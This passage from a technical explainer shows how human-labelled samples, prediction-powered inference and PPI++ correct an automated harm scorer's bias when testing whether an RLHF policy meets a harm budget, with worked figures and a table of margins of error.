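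Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's recall and false-alarm rate across models before sharing labels. This comparison showed a clear difference on biology. It showed no clear difference on maths, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost tied, so passing the check doesn't make shared labels safe.

Han's human-adjusted harm rates all come from one audit, so they assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every policy.

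### Fresh labels from the final policy

Trainers can avoid this assumption by having people label a random sample of the final policy's answers. The simplest approach is to run HC-RLHF's safety test on these labels instead of learned costs. If people judge 40 of 500 answers harmful, the upper bound at δ = 0.1 is 9.6%, so the policy passes with a budget of 10%. The test bounds the rate of harm as those annotators define it, even if the scorer is inaccurate.

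Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with the scorer's verdicts on many more answers. It estimates the scorer's bias on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the scorer's overall average:

estimated harm = scorer's average on all answers + average of (label − score) on labelled answers

Suppose the scorer flags 9.0% of 20,000 answers. In a random sample of 500 of those answers, people call 56 harmful (11.2%), and the scorer flags 50 (10.0%), 40 of them correctly. The correction adds the 1.2-point difference to the scorer's overall rate, raising the estimated harm rate from 9.0% to 10.2%.

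A refinement called PPI++ gives the scorer less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

estimated harm = sample's harm rate + w × (flagged rate on all answers − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the basic method, and w = 0 ignores the scorer. With Fiedler's formula for the best weight, w is about 0.76 here:

| Estimate | Rate of harm | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 9.0% | 0.4 points, ignoring bias |
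| Human labels alone | 11.2% | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.2% | 2.0 points |
| PPI++ | 10.4% | 1.9 points |

The scorer's small margin is misleading because it leaves out the scorer's bias. Trainers would need about 900 human labels to match the basic method's margin without the scorer. A useless scorer would save no labels, but PPI++ would give it almost no weight and rely on the human sample.

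With the basic method and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on harm is about 11.5%, so this policy fails a 10% budget even though the scorer's average is within it. If the bias and the margin stayed the same, the scorer's average would have to fall to about 7.5% for the policy to pass. But lowering the average requires more training, which can change the bias, so a new sample of outputs from the retrained policy would have to be labeled.
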